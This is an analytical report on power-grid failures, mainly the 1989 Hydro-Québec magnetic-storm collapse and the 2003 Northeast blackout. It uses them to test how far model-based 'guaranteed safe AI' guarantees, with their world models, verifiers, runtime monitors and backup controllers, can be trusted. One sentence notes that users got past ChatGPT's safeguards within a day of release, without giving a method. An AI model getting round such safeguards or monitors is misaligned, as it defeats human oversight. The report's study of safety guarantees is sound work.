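# Infrastructure failures from unmodeled conditions as tests of model-based safety guarantees

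## How grid operators use models, and what a model-based guarantee promises

Electricity grids and telephone networks are too large to run by direct observation, so their operators use mathematical models to work out how much a network can carry, which breakdowns it can survive and what to do next. These models are usually good enough, but several of the worst failures on record, from the collapse of Québec's power grid in 1989 to the blackout of Spain and Portugal in 2025, involved an unmodeled condition, meaning a state, hazard, dependence or behavior that affected the event but that the operators' model left out or ruled out.

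*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to back safety-critical AI systems with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee would hold relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave that people can use to compute the consequences of actions. It would be valid only if the world model is right. Grid operators have worked under a similar condition for decades, and their failures are evidence of how models can be wrong.

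### Balance, voltage and protection

A grid connects generators to customers through a mesh of high-voltage lines. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official 2004 report on a blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, explains two physical facts that make a grid hard to run. Storing electricity in bulk is expensive, so generators have to produce nearly all of it at the moment customers use it. Operators also cannot send alternating current down a chosen line, because it spreads over every available path in inverse proportion to the path's impedance (its opposition to the current).

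A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. North American grids run at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second, and their conventional generators all spin in step. If customers draw more power than the plants put in, the spinning generators supply the difference from their own energy and slow down. With a surplus, they speed up. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes how, when a large plant fails, the inertia of the remaining generators covers the missing power for a few seconds. In that time governors, the devices that regulate each plant's output, respond to the falling speed and let more steam into the turbines. If the frequency still falls below 59.5 hertz (59.3 in Texas), relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding. The margin is small, since 59.5 hertz is less than 1%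 below normal. Wind, solar and battery plants connect through power electronics and do not inherently supply inertia, but they can respond to a change in frequency much faster than a steam valve can.

Voltage is more local. It depends on reactive power, the energy that alternating-current equipment stores in its electric and magnetic fields and that motors and transformers need to work. Generators and banks of capacitors supply it, but on heavily loaded lines it travels only short distances. A region's voltage can therefore collapse even when there is plenty of generating capacity somewhere on the network. Too much voltage is also dangerous, because it can overcome equipment's insulation and cause electric arcs.

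A power line can carry only so much current, because current heats the metal, which expands and makes the line sag toward whatever is underneath it. Engineers usually give a line one rating for normal use and a higher one for emergencies.

Protection relays disconnect equipment before it suffers damage. The most common type on transmission lines divides the measured voltage by the current to get an apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low impedance normally means a fault. For example, a relay that measures 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes calculates 200 ohms, and if its threshold is 70 ohms, the line stays in service. If neighboring lines then fail and this one picks up their load, the current might triple to 3,000 amperes and the voltage sag to 180,000. The impedance is now 60 ohms, so the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. (The figures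 are invented, but the Task Force describes the mechanism.) Each relay has three zones. The first covers most of the line and acts at once. The second covers the whole line and a little more, and acts after a slight delay. The third is a slower backup that reaches well past the line's far end. Because it reaches farthest, it has the highest threshold and is the most likely to disconnect the line during an overload.

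When a line trips, its flow shifts onto the others. This can cause a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one overloads or disconnects more equipment. The Task Force judged that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. Operators therefore have to use calculations to prevent one from starting.

### Planning for the season

Planners begin months or years ahead by asking whether there will be enough power plants. The traditional measure is the reserve margin: expected generating capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. PJM (2026), the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, expects 182,426 megawatts of operational capacity this winter against a peak of about 147,500. That gives

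(182,426 − 147,500) / 147,500 ≈ 23.7%

or about 21.5% after setting aside the 3,200 megawatts that PJM expects to export. For the 2025 planning year the requirement was 17.7%, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization, and the forecast margin was 35.6%. (The two winters' figures may not count capacity in the same way, so the gap between them is a poor measure of decline.)

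A common standard in North America is that customers should lose power for lack of supply on no more than about one day in ten years. Power Magazine reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and monitors reliability standards, uses criteria close to that threshold to mark a region as high risk. In *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Henry explains that NERC's analysts now base their findings on probabilistic measures, with the margin at peak demand as a more traditional supplement. They found elevated or high risk in 13 of 23 areas.

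A probability of this kind depends on what the planners assumed about weather, demand and breakdowns. Planners do test more than one assumption. ReliabilityFirst compares a "50/50" forecast, which demand is as likely to exceed as not, with a "90/10" forecast, which demand has a 10% chance of exceeding. The conclusions can differ a good deal. FERC (2025), the US federal energy regulator, expected every NERC area to have adequate resources last winter under normal operating conditions, and treated extreme weather as a separate case. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC has warned this year that limits on transmission lines and gas pipelines could leave parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England short of power in extreme weather. A simple reserve margin doesn't account for pipeline limits, because it counts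 a gas plant's megawatts whether or not the gas will arrive.

### The N-1 rule

Having enough plants does not settle whether the network can deliver their power. For that the central principle is the N-1 rule, the requirement that the grid survive the loss of any single major element. (N stands for the number of elements in service.)

Suppose three identical lines together carry 900 megawatts into a city, and each can carry up to 500. In normal operation each carries 300. If one fails, the other two carry 450 each, which is within the limit, so the rule holds. If two fail, the last line has to carry all 900, so its relay trips it and the city loses power.

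After the first failure, the rule requires operators to find the new worst case and, under the policy in force in 2003, restore the grid within 30 minutes to a condition in which it could survive that too. With two lines left, operators would have to reduce the flow into the city from 900 megawatts to 500, and either get the other 400 from plants inside the city or shed that much load.

The example is simplified, because real lines are rarely identical. If the first line has half the impedance of the other two, the 900 megawatts divide as 450, 225 and 225. If the first line then fails, the others carry 450 each, as before. But if the second fails, the first carries 600 and the third 300. This puts the first line over its limit and breaks the rule, even though the two surviving lines have a combined capacity of 1,000 megawatts. Operators need a model of the whole network, with the right impedances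 and the right list of lines in service, to find this overload, because adding up capacities doesn't reveal it.

Control rooms build that picture with a state estimator, software that computes the grid's present state from measurements and a network model. The measurements cover only some of the equipment, so the software calculates the remaining voltages and flows from the equations. If the second of the three identical lines in the earlier example has dropped out but nobody has updated the model, the meters show 450 megawatts on each surviving line, while the model, with three lines in service, implies 300. No solution fits both, so the state estimator returns a result with a large error or no result at all.

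A mismatch like that is useful as evidence that the model is wrong, but it also leaves the next step, contingency analysis, without a starting point. Contingency analysis repeatedly calculates what would happen if each listed piece of equipment failed. By 2004, one model of the eastern North American grid contained more than 55,000 lines and transformers. Checking the loss of each one takes more than 55,000 calculations, and checking the loss of every pair would take about 1.5 billion.

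Operators do prepare for double losses in a few places, such as around a dense city or where two lines share the same towers and one lightning strike could take out both. Losing both lines to one strike is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several components at once. Such failures undermine a calculation used throughout safety engineering. If two components each fail one time in a thousand, independently of each other, both fail together one time in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give a general version of this calculation when discussing how an autonomous vehicle can combine different sensors. But if one cause can disable both components, the true figure may be nearly one in a thousand. The Task Force similarly says that several failures in one area of a grid are probably connected and that planners should have anticipated them.

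### World model, specification and verifier

The case for guaranteed safe AI starts from the limits of testing. Finding a failure shows that a system is unsafe, but finding none proves much less. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They would like AI to follow the path of civil engineering. They note that about a quarter of the bridges Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

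Their framework has three components. The world model lets an analyst work out what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can audit. Ordinary software verification can often manage without a world model because it proves facts about a program's inputs and outputs. Verifying that nobody will come to harm requires one because harm depends on what the outputs cause.

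The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The framework also allows a weaker guarantee, an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value as computing power increases.

Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three conditions. The specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, the verifier has to deliver a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model, and all potential future effects relevant to the specification should be "modelled (and – if feasible – conservatively overapproximated) by the world model." "If feasible" qualifies only the overapproximation, so every relevant effect has to be modelled regardless of feasibility. The operators' models failed to meet this requirement.

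Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models of their own |
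| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | Nothing; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Grid models do this too. Their equations for current on a line rest on well-understood physics, while their forecasts of demand and breakdowns are statistical. Good physics is not enough, though. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would leave out facts about initial conditions, such as the state of the human cells that a molecule might poison. In the three-line example, the equations were correct but the list of lines in service was wrong.

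### Overapproximation, monitors and backups

A world model can be useful without being exact. For example, one model might predict the temperature of a piece of equipment at every moment, while another implies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The second model can't be used to tell 20 degrees from 45, but it can be true even when the first is slightly wrong. If the equipment is safe at every temperature below 50, the second model is enough to prove that it is safe.

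The vaguer model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every behavior that can occur and may include some that can't. Its soundness depends on the limit being correct. If the equipment can reach 55 degrees, the model is unsound, and a more careful proof can't fix it.

The same idea works for things that nobody can predict well, including people. The modeler specifies a class of possible behaviors, without assigning probabilities to them, and requires the verifier to establish safety for every one. The N-1 rule treats equipment the same way. It requires the grid to survive the loss of any single line, without estimating which line is most likely to fail. In planning terms, these single losses form an uncertainty set, the range of conditions under which a plan has to be safe, and the set excludes the loss of two lines at once.

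Operators could plan for more lines failing at once, but they could then deliver less power. With three identical lines rated at 500 megawatts each, a plan that has to survive the loss of any one line can deliver 1,000 megawatts, and a plan that has to survive the loss of any two can deliver 500. A plan that has to survive the loss of all three can deliver nothing. Its guarantee is vacuous, which means that it is so cautious that no useful action meets it, or that it promises nothing of value. Anyone building a conservative model has to choose a point between leaving out a real danger and ruling out every action.

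Because a model may stop being accurate after deployment, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the monitor finds signs that they don't, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching the AI off may not be enough, because a moving car or a live grid is unsafe without a controller. In their example of an autonomous vehicle, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, so it should still work in conditions where the main system fails. Developers could also deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. Their paper also gives a formula for how a small chance of model error compounds over time, and critics dispute whether adequate world models are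 possible at all. This report discusses both points after the cases.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Possible early demonstrations of the approach included balancing electricity grids and allocating radio beams and channels in 5G mobile networks. A "gatekeeper" would allow an AI system to act only within agreed limits, and teams of people would audit the mathematical models, because the whole certification depends on them. The programme aimed to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain, but ARIA later changed its direction.

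### What to ask of each failure

Set beside the framework, ordinary grid operation already has most of the parts:

| Guaranteed safe AI | Grid operation |
|---|---|
| World model | Network equations, forecasts, and the list of failures to check |
| Safety specification | Flows and voltages within limits, and no cascade |
| Verifier | Contingency analysis |
| Runtime monitor | Alarms, and mismatches between measurements and the network model |
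| Backup controller | Automatic load shedding |

Unlike a formal safety proof, contingency analysis is a set of simulations and produces no proof certificate, and the N-1 rule was never a sound overapproximation of everything that can happen to a grid. But both lead to the same kind of conclusion, that the system stays safe if the world behaves as the model allows. When the world behaves differently, this conditional is still true but gives no assurance of safety. The city lost power even though the engineer who certified the three lines at 900 megawatts under the N-1 rule made no mistake in the calculation.

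The first things to establish about a failure are what the operators' model predicted or ruled out and what happened instead. The next is whether anyone knew the fact missing from the model, perhaps from an earlier investigation or in a neighboring company's control room. If someone did, the operators could have added it to the model, and the failure is evidence of a flaw in how people build and update models more than of a limit on what models can contain. If nobody knew it, only a wider safety margin or a monitor could have helped.

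The last question is whether a monitor could have detected the problem in time. It would have needed a measurement that the unmodeled condition affected, and a response fast enough to help. The time available ranges from minutes to fractions of a second. The 30-minute limit for returning to N-1 security gives operators time to make telephone calls. In 2003 the operator that oversaw much of the Midwest normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. Inertia covers the loss of a power plant for a few seconds, and a relay can trip a line in less than a tenth of a second.

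## The 1989 Hydro-Québec collapse and currents induced by a magnetic storm

On March 13, 1989, a magnetic storm blacked out almost all of Québec in less than two minutes. Engineers had known for years that such storms could disturb power grids, but the relay settings on some of the Québec grid's most important equipment made too little allowance for them.

### How a magnetic storm drives current through a grid

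The Sun sometimes throws out large clouds of charged particles, called coronal mass ejections. FERC's *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016), which approved the main American rule on this hazard, gives their travel time to Earth as 17 to 96 hours. When they arrive, they disturb Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field induces an electric field in the ground, measured in volts per kilometer. The electric field is strongest where the magnetic field changes fastest, usually toward the magnetic poles, and over rock that conducts electricity poorly.

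A long power line offers an easier path than resistive rock. The electric field acts as a source of voltage along the line and drives a geomagnetically induced current, which enters and leaves through the grounded transformers at the ends. For example, a field of 2 volts per kilometer along a 500-kilometer line adds up to 1,000 volts. That is tiny beside the 735,000 volts of Québec's main lines, but if the whole circuit has a resistance of only 5 ohms, it drives 200 amperes. (These figures are only an illustration.)

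The induced current takes between ten seconds and several minutes to complete a cycle, so on a 60-hertz grid it is nearly a direct current. A transformer's iron core normally magnetizes equally in both directions during each cycle. The induced current pushes the magnetization toward one side, so the iron saturates for half of every cycle, meaning that it can't magnetize much further. The winding then draws a large spike of current. According to NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016), the transformer absorbs more reactive power, which lowers the voltage around it, and injects harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid's frequency. These effects develop within seconds. The transformer also heats up over 5 to 20 minutes.

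Québec's geography and the layout of its grid made it vulnerable to magnetic storms. The province lies at a high magnetic latitude. Hydro-Québec's *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm* explains that it also sits on a large shield of rock, which keeps current from flowing through the earth. Most of its power comes from dams in the north, over two corridors each about 1,000 kilometers long.

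### The night of March 13

To hold the voltage steady over such distances, Hydro-Québec used seven static compensators on the corridor from James Bay. These devices supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second. *A 21st Century View of the March 1989 Magnetic Storm* (Boteler, 2019) traces the storm to two coronal mass ejections. By the evening of March 12 the voltage had become unstable, and operators were correcting it.

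According to Béland and Small's *Space Weather Effects on Power Transmission Systems*, all seven compensators tripped in less than a minute at 2:45 a.m. The voltage began to collapse, and 8 seconds later the James Bay power stations separated from the grid. The Churchill Falls station in Labrador separated 6 seconds after that, and the rest of the network went down less than 20 seconds later.

According to a statement Hydro-Québec issued two days after the collapse, reproduced by Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, five lines from James Bay had tripped, cutting off 9,450 megawatts of generation when customers were using about 21,350. No grid can easily absorb the loss of 44% of its supply within seconds. Astronomy's *March 13, 1989* reports that 6 million people were without power for nine to 12 hours. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled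 Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, cite an estimate of $6.5 million for direct equipment damage.

Harmonics tripped the compensators. A capacitor passes current more easily at higher frequencies, so harmonics can push enough extra current through a compensator to trip the relays that protect it from overload. Béland and Small report that Hydro-Québec's engineers examined the compensators afterward, found the protection limit "set too low", and raised it significantly, which suggests that the equipment could have stayed in service. Like the relay that trips a heavily loaded line as if it were faulty, these relays responded to a real measurement, but their settings were based on the wrong assumption that it indicated a dangerous overload.

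This was also a common-cause failure, because the storm covered the whole corridor at once. A study that removes one compensator at a time can miss the danger of several failing together.

### What engineers already knew

The hazard was known before 1989. Eos' *Blasts from the Past* describes a storm in August 1972 that caused widespread disturbances to electrical and communication grids. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) attributes the lack of significant preparations in Québec to the short warning. That may explain why nobody reduced the flows on the lines that night, but it doesn't explain the relay settings, which engineers choose long before any particular storm.

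Béland and Small do not explain how Hydro-Québec chose the limit. Lack of experience probably contributed, since the company called the storm the strongest since it had commissioned its 735,000-volt system. Engineers who knew in general that storms disturb grids would still have had to calculate how much harmonic current a severe one would send through a compensator, and then check the relays against that figure.

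New Zealand's experience suggests that this step is easy to miss even after a famous failure. Transpower, the national grid operator, had considered the risk low because its lines were fairly short, the country lies at middle latitudes and many transformers had resistors in their ground connections. This argument was plausible, but nobody had tested it. On November 6, 2001, a magnetic storm tripped the compensator serving Christchurch and a transformer feeding Dunedin. The compensator was undamaged, and its relay had tripped before when the same kind of harmonic was present. The transformer was beyond repair, though it may already have been close to failure. Staff took 15 to 20 minutes to suspect a magnetic storm, and confirmed it by searching the internet.

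### What Hydro-Québec changed

Besides raising the limit, Hydro-Québec set the compensators' relays to sound an alarm instead of tripping during a magnetic alert. This accepts some risk to the compensators to keep them working when the grid most needs them. In a strong storm, operators also cut the maximum flow on all major lines by 10%, keep as many lines as possible in service and suspend tests.

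Instruments at eight substations now measure the voltage asymmetry that saturated transformers produce and send an alert when it passes about 2% to 3%. They are a runtime monitor for the ordinary operating rules, but they give no advance warning, so Hydro-Québec also subscribes to a forecasting service. The warning matters because in 1989 the James Bay stations separated 8 seconds after the compensators tripped, too soon for operators to do anything.

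By 1996 the company had also put capacitors in series with several of its main lines. It had planned them before the blackout to make the grid more stable, but they also block direct current. Béland and Small conclude that the main network can now operate correctly "during any realistic geomagnetic storm". That assurance depends on which storms count as realistic, which American regulators later had to define numerically.

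### The benchmark storm in TPL-007

FERC ordered NERC to write rules for magnetic storms in May 2013, 24 years after the blackout. Operating procedures came first, and the planning standard, TPL-007, followed in 2016. It covers grids with large grounded transformers connected at 200,000 volts or more. Planners must calculate at least once every five years how their grid would perform in a benchmark storm, and plan how to correct any weakness they find. Owners must also check the heating of individual transformers if the calculated current reaches 75 amperes per phase.

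The benchmark is an electric field of 8 volts per kilometer, for a place at 60 degrees magnetic latitude with Québec's geology. Planners elsewhere scale it:

E = 8 × α × β

Here α adjusts for latitude and β for the ground. NERC approximates α as 0.001 × e^(0.115L), where L is the magnetic latitude in degrees, and keeps it between 0.1 and 1. At 55 degrees α is 0.56, so a utility there with Québec's geology has to plan for about 4.5 volts per kilometer.

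NERC's drafting team wanted its benchmark to represent a storm that occurs about once in 100 years, but detailed magnetic records from before the 1980s are scarce. The team took readings from stations in northern Europe for 1993 through 2013, calculated the electric fields they would have produced in Québec's ground, and averaged the results over areas about 500 kilometers wide. The data do not include the 1989 storm, but the team used an Ottawa recording of it to set how the benchmark field varies over time. The team extrapolated the data by eye to a 100-year storm and got 3 to 8 volts per kilometer. Its preferred statistical model gave a best estimate of 3.72 volts per kilometer, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 5.77.

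A value of 8 looks cautious on those figures, but another model, which used only the highest value from each year, had an upper end of 12.33. The team had a reasonable case for preferring the model that used more of the data, but the difference shows how much the margin depends on the choice of model when the record is so short.

### Is the benchmark too low?

The most detailed criticism came from Rivera and Backhaus (2015) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1*. They analyzed eight stations from the same European network without averaging them together. Their 100-year estimates ran from 8.4 to 16.6 volts per kilometer, with a mean of 13.2. They also objected that NERC had counted every 10-second reading as an independent event, although readings within about two minutes of each other are correlated. Counting them this way adds many moderate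 readings from either side of each peak, which makes the largest fields look rarer than they are.

NERC replied that voltage collapse is a regional event, so a regional average is the right measure. Its team divided a 500-kilometer square of the North American grid into 25 cells and multiplied the field by 2.5 in one cell at a time. Only a small set of transformers carried much more current. This is a fair answer for regional collapse, but a weaker one for damage to transformers where the field peaks. The counting objection is weaker against the 5.77 figure because NERC calculated that figure from daily maxima.

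The disagreement over latitude is harder to settle. Rivera and Backhaus found that in very strong storms the magnetic disturbance develops a second peak near 52 degrees magnetic latitude, around New York City, where NERC's formula reduces the benchmark to about 40% of its full value. But their data included very few storms of that strength, and only one in the most extreme group.

Resilient Societies (2017), an advocacy group, complained that NERC had not validated the benchmark with data from the North American grid. It had asked FERC to multiply the expected field by two to four as a safety margin. FERC (2017), in a second order of the same title, refused to add an "arbitrary" factor and said that research should guide improvements. The researcher David Roodman told FERC that 8 volts per kilometer was suitably conservative, except perhaps in the far south of the United States, but that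 a uniform field was unrealistic. He wanted planners to simulate many more storms. That would widen the uncertainty set to cover storms of different shapes, which a multiplier alone can't do.

FERC approved the benchmark but required a supplement that was not based only on averages. In March 2017, NERC's draft value was 17 volts per kilometer (NERC, 2017). By October, NERC had lowered it to 12 in its *Supplemental Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2017), roughly the upper end of the 95% interval for individual stations. The best estimate was about 7, well below Rivera and Backhaus's 13.2. Neither figure involved averaging, so much of the disagreement came from how each team extrapolated from two decades of data to a century.

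### The storms of May 2024 and after

In May 2024 the strongest magnetic storm in 20 years tested these preparations. Olson (2026), in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid*, reports that the North American grid stayed stable and served all its load for the three days, despite the highest induced currents in a NERC database that goes back to 2013. Forecasters' warnings gave operators time to take precautions. NERC received five reports of affected equipment, two of them outages of voltage-support equipment, in the Southeast and the mid-Atlantic. Such equipment was still vulnerable, as it had been in Québec in 1989, but this time the outages were isolated. NERC also lists voltage oscillations at a solar plant and a battery bank, which hardly existed on the grid in 1989.

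New Zealand did much better in the May 2024 storm than in 2001. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5* (Mac Manus, 2025) describes how Transpower's operators carried out a plan they had trained for, with no effect on supply. The current at a Dunedin transformer peaked at about 113 amperes, compared with a modeled 200 amperes without the plan. NERC received no reports of equipment outages caused by storms in 2025, although in November one monitor in the Midwest recorded one of the region's three highest peak currents, as it had in May 2024.

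Oughton and colleagues place the May 2024 storm between the 50-year and 100-year levels, so surviving it does not show that the benchmark is high enough. The storm does provide some evidence about the scaling. Wilkerson (2025), in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, found that a linear relationship with NERC's α and β could estimate the peak current at a site. This somewhat weakens the Los Alamos criticism, because Rivera and Backhaus expected the latitude formula to fail in storms that strong.

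The electric field near Boulder, Colorado, may have exceeded NERC's benchmark during the 2024 storm. *Ground Effects of the 2024 Mother's Day Superstorm* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field there stayed below 1.1 volts per kilometer, and compares this with a local benchmark of about 5.4. NERC's own formula gives a benchmark of only about 0.6, based on Boulder's magnetic latitude of about 48 degrees and NERC's ground factor of 0.28. If the measured peak was close to 1.1, it was nearly double that benchmark. One station can exceed a regional average without refuting it, but the measurement does not show the wide margin that Chen and colleagues describe.

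*A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) draws on a longer record, with data from 92 past storms, readings from American and Canadian observatories, and measurements of how the ground responds. This partly addresses Resilient Societies' complaint. Using similar methods, Oughton and colleagues estimate isolated peaks of about 12 volts per kilometer in May 2024 and about 25 in a 100-year storm. These estimates are for the worst single locations, so they are not comparable with the 8-volt average. The supplement is meant for local peaks, though, and the 100-year estimate is about twice its 12 volts per kilometer.

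Even with the correct field strength, planners would have to work out which harmonics it produces and which relays would respond. NERC's *May 2024 GMD Event Review Plan* (2024) aimed to compare measured harmonics with modeled ones only "where feasible". Oughton and colleagues estimate that a 1-in-250-year storm could cut off power to about 5.7 million Americans through transformer heating. Their estimate excludes voltage collapse, which is how Québec's grid failed.

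## The 2003 Northeast blackout and the failure of monitoring software

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began near Cleveland cut power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, interrupting 61,800 megawatts of demand. The control rooms had models that could have shown the danger an hour before the collapse. But one model was missing a line outage, nobody consulted another model, and the program that should have alerted operators to failed lines had stopped working without anyone noticing.

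Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Its chronology, in Eastern Daylight Time, includes these events:

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Stuart–Atlanta line trips | The regional coordinator's model still shows it in service |
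| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Nobody notices |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips | The coordinator detects an overload and telephones FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton line trips for the last time | The coordinator's contingency analysis works again |
| 15:42 | | A FirstEnergy operator reports the computer trouble |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star line trips | |

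### The grid at 15:05

Demand was high but manageable that day for FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. It peaked at 12,165 megawatts, below the 13,299 the utility had handled before. The investigators built a model of the network, checked it against measured flows and tested it against more than 800 possible failures. Just before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, the grid could have survived any one of these failures, so it met the N-1 rule. The investigators therefore ruled out earlier conditions, such as low voltages and heavy flows across the region, as direct causes.

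The margin was thin, though. The Cleveland-Akron area was using 6,715 megawatts and generating only about 3,000. A 597-megawatt unit, Eastlake 5, had tripped at 13:31 as its operator tried to raise its output of reactive power. If the Perry nuclear plant had failed next, another 150 megawatts of demand could have caused a voltage collapse. The investigators found no FirstEnergy plan for losing Perry.

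The grid lost N-1 security when the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05:41. No line was over its limit yet, but losing the Hanna–Juniper line would push another line past its emergency rating, and losing the Perry nuclear plant would do the same to two lines. Under the rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to restore N-1 security. Hanna–Juniper failed after 26 minutes, so operators could have known of the first failure immediately, followed the rule, and still not restored security before the second.

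### The line missing from MISO's model

MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy, should have caught the problem. At about 12:15, its state estimator returned a solution with a large error because the model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. The analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the software automatically while working on the model, and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

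MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then the model was wrong again. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had hit a tree at 14:02, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically because the line was in another coordinator's area, PJM's. An engineer suspected the line by 15:09, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. MISO called PJM to check at about 15:29. Contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and the tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrolled cascade.

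The state estimator partly worked as a runtime monitor, but MISO's staff took about 50 minutes to trace the mismatch, and in that time they had no contingency analysis for any part of their region. The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows around Cleveland, but a single wrong entry for it disabled the calculation for the whole network.

MISO's second tool monitored selected groups of lines using a shared list of outages. Companies did not have to update the list in real time, so the tool still treated Harding–Chamberlin as in service. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, published in July 2004, concludes that with up-to-date data the tool would have flagged the danger as early as 15:10. MISO's computers had also received signals that circuit breakers on Harding–Chamberlin had opened, but the software could not yet identify a line failure from open breakers. MISO learned of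 the failure from a log that evening.

### FirstEnergy's alarms

FirstEnergy's control software collected readings from across its grid and sounded an alarm when equipment failed or passed a limit. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data overflowed its buffers. NERC describes this as an "infinite loop lockup".

The usual explanation for the loop, which came from the software's vendor, GE, is a race condition. In this kind of bug, two parts of a program use the same data at the same time, and the result depends on their exact timing. If both change a list at once, for example, they can leave it in a state the programmers never planned for, and a program that reads the list may then loop forever. Testers can run such software for years without hitting the timing that triggers the bug.

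At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarms failed. A backup took over automatically, but it received the alarm program still stalled and failed 13 minutes later. A backup server protects against hardware failure, but this fault was in the software that was transferred to it. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds, and many of the control room's paper charts kept recording the last valid reading as a flat line.

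FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers and restarted the main one by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. When an operator told them at 15:42 that nothing was updating, they discussed restarting the entire system but decided against it because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was in trouble. They restarted the system early the next morning, which fixed the problem.

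Most of the control system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and to a neighboring utility, American Electric Power (AEP). FirstEnergy's operators could have found the failed line on their own displays, but they saw no reason to look because they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. That absence was itself a clue that the alarms had failed. NERC's investigators noted that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect a problem with the alarms, and that scores of routine ones would normally have arrived in that time.

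### The telephone calls

The operators also received evidence by telephone. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about the Star–South Canton line, which had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and saw no problem. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site and got the same answer. AEP's staff then treated their own relay data as a "fluke".

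From 15:35, FirstEnergy received calls more frequently. Power plants reported voltage spikes, MISO asked about an overload, and Perry's operator warned that the plant might not stay on much longer. A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree but mistakenly identified it as Eastlake–Juniper, and FirstEnergy's screens showed power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper. After PJM called at 15:56 about another overload, FirstEnergy's staff still believed the trouble was on someone else's system.

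It is reasonable for operators to trust their screens over a caller when the screens are current, since one odd report is often a mistake on the caller's end. But FirstEnergy had no automatic check on whether its alarms still worked, so its operators couldn't tell when to stop trusting the screens. They also rarely shared information with each other. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the one responsible for transmission lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

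### Why lines failed below their ratings

The Harding–Chamberlin transmission line was carrying 44% of its rated load when it tripped. Hanna–Juniper tripped at 88% of its rated load, and Star–South Canton at 93% of its emergency rating. A line's rating assumes that the space underneath is clear, and under these lines it was not. The Task Force blamed overgrown trees rather than excessive sag, and at 44% of its rating, Harding–Chamberlin could not have sagged dangerously even in still air.

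The trees near FirstEnergy's lines had been growing for years. At the Harding–Chamberlin site, the conductor hung about 46 and a half feet above the ground, and investigators found a felled tree whose incomplete remains measured 42 feet. Near Star–South Canton, they found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of the cleared strip. When Hanna–Juniper failed, a tree-trimming crew was working three spans away. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year and cut vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, and NERC had no rule on tree clearance at the time.

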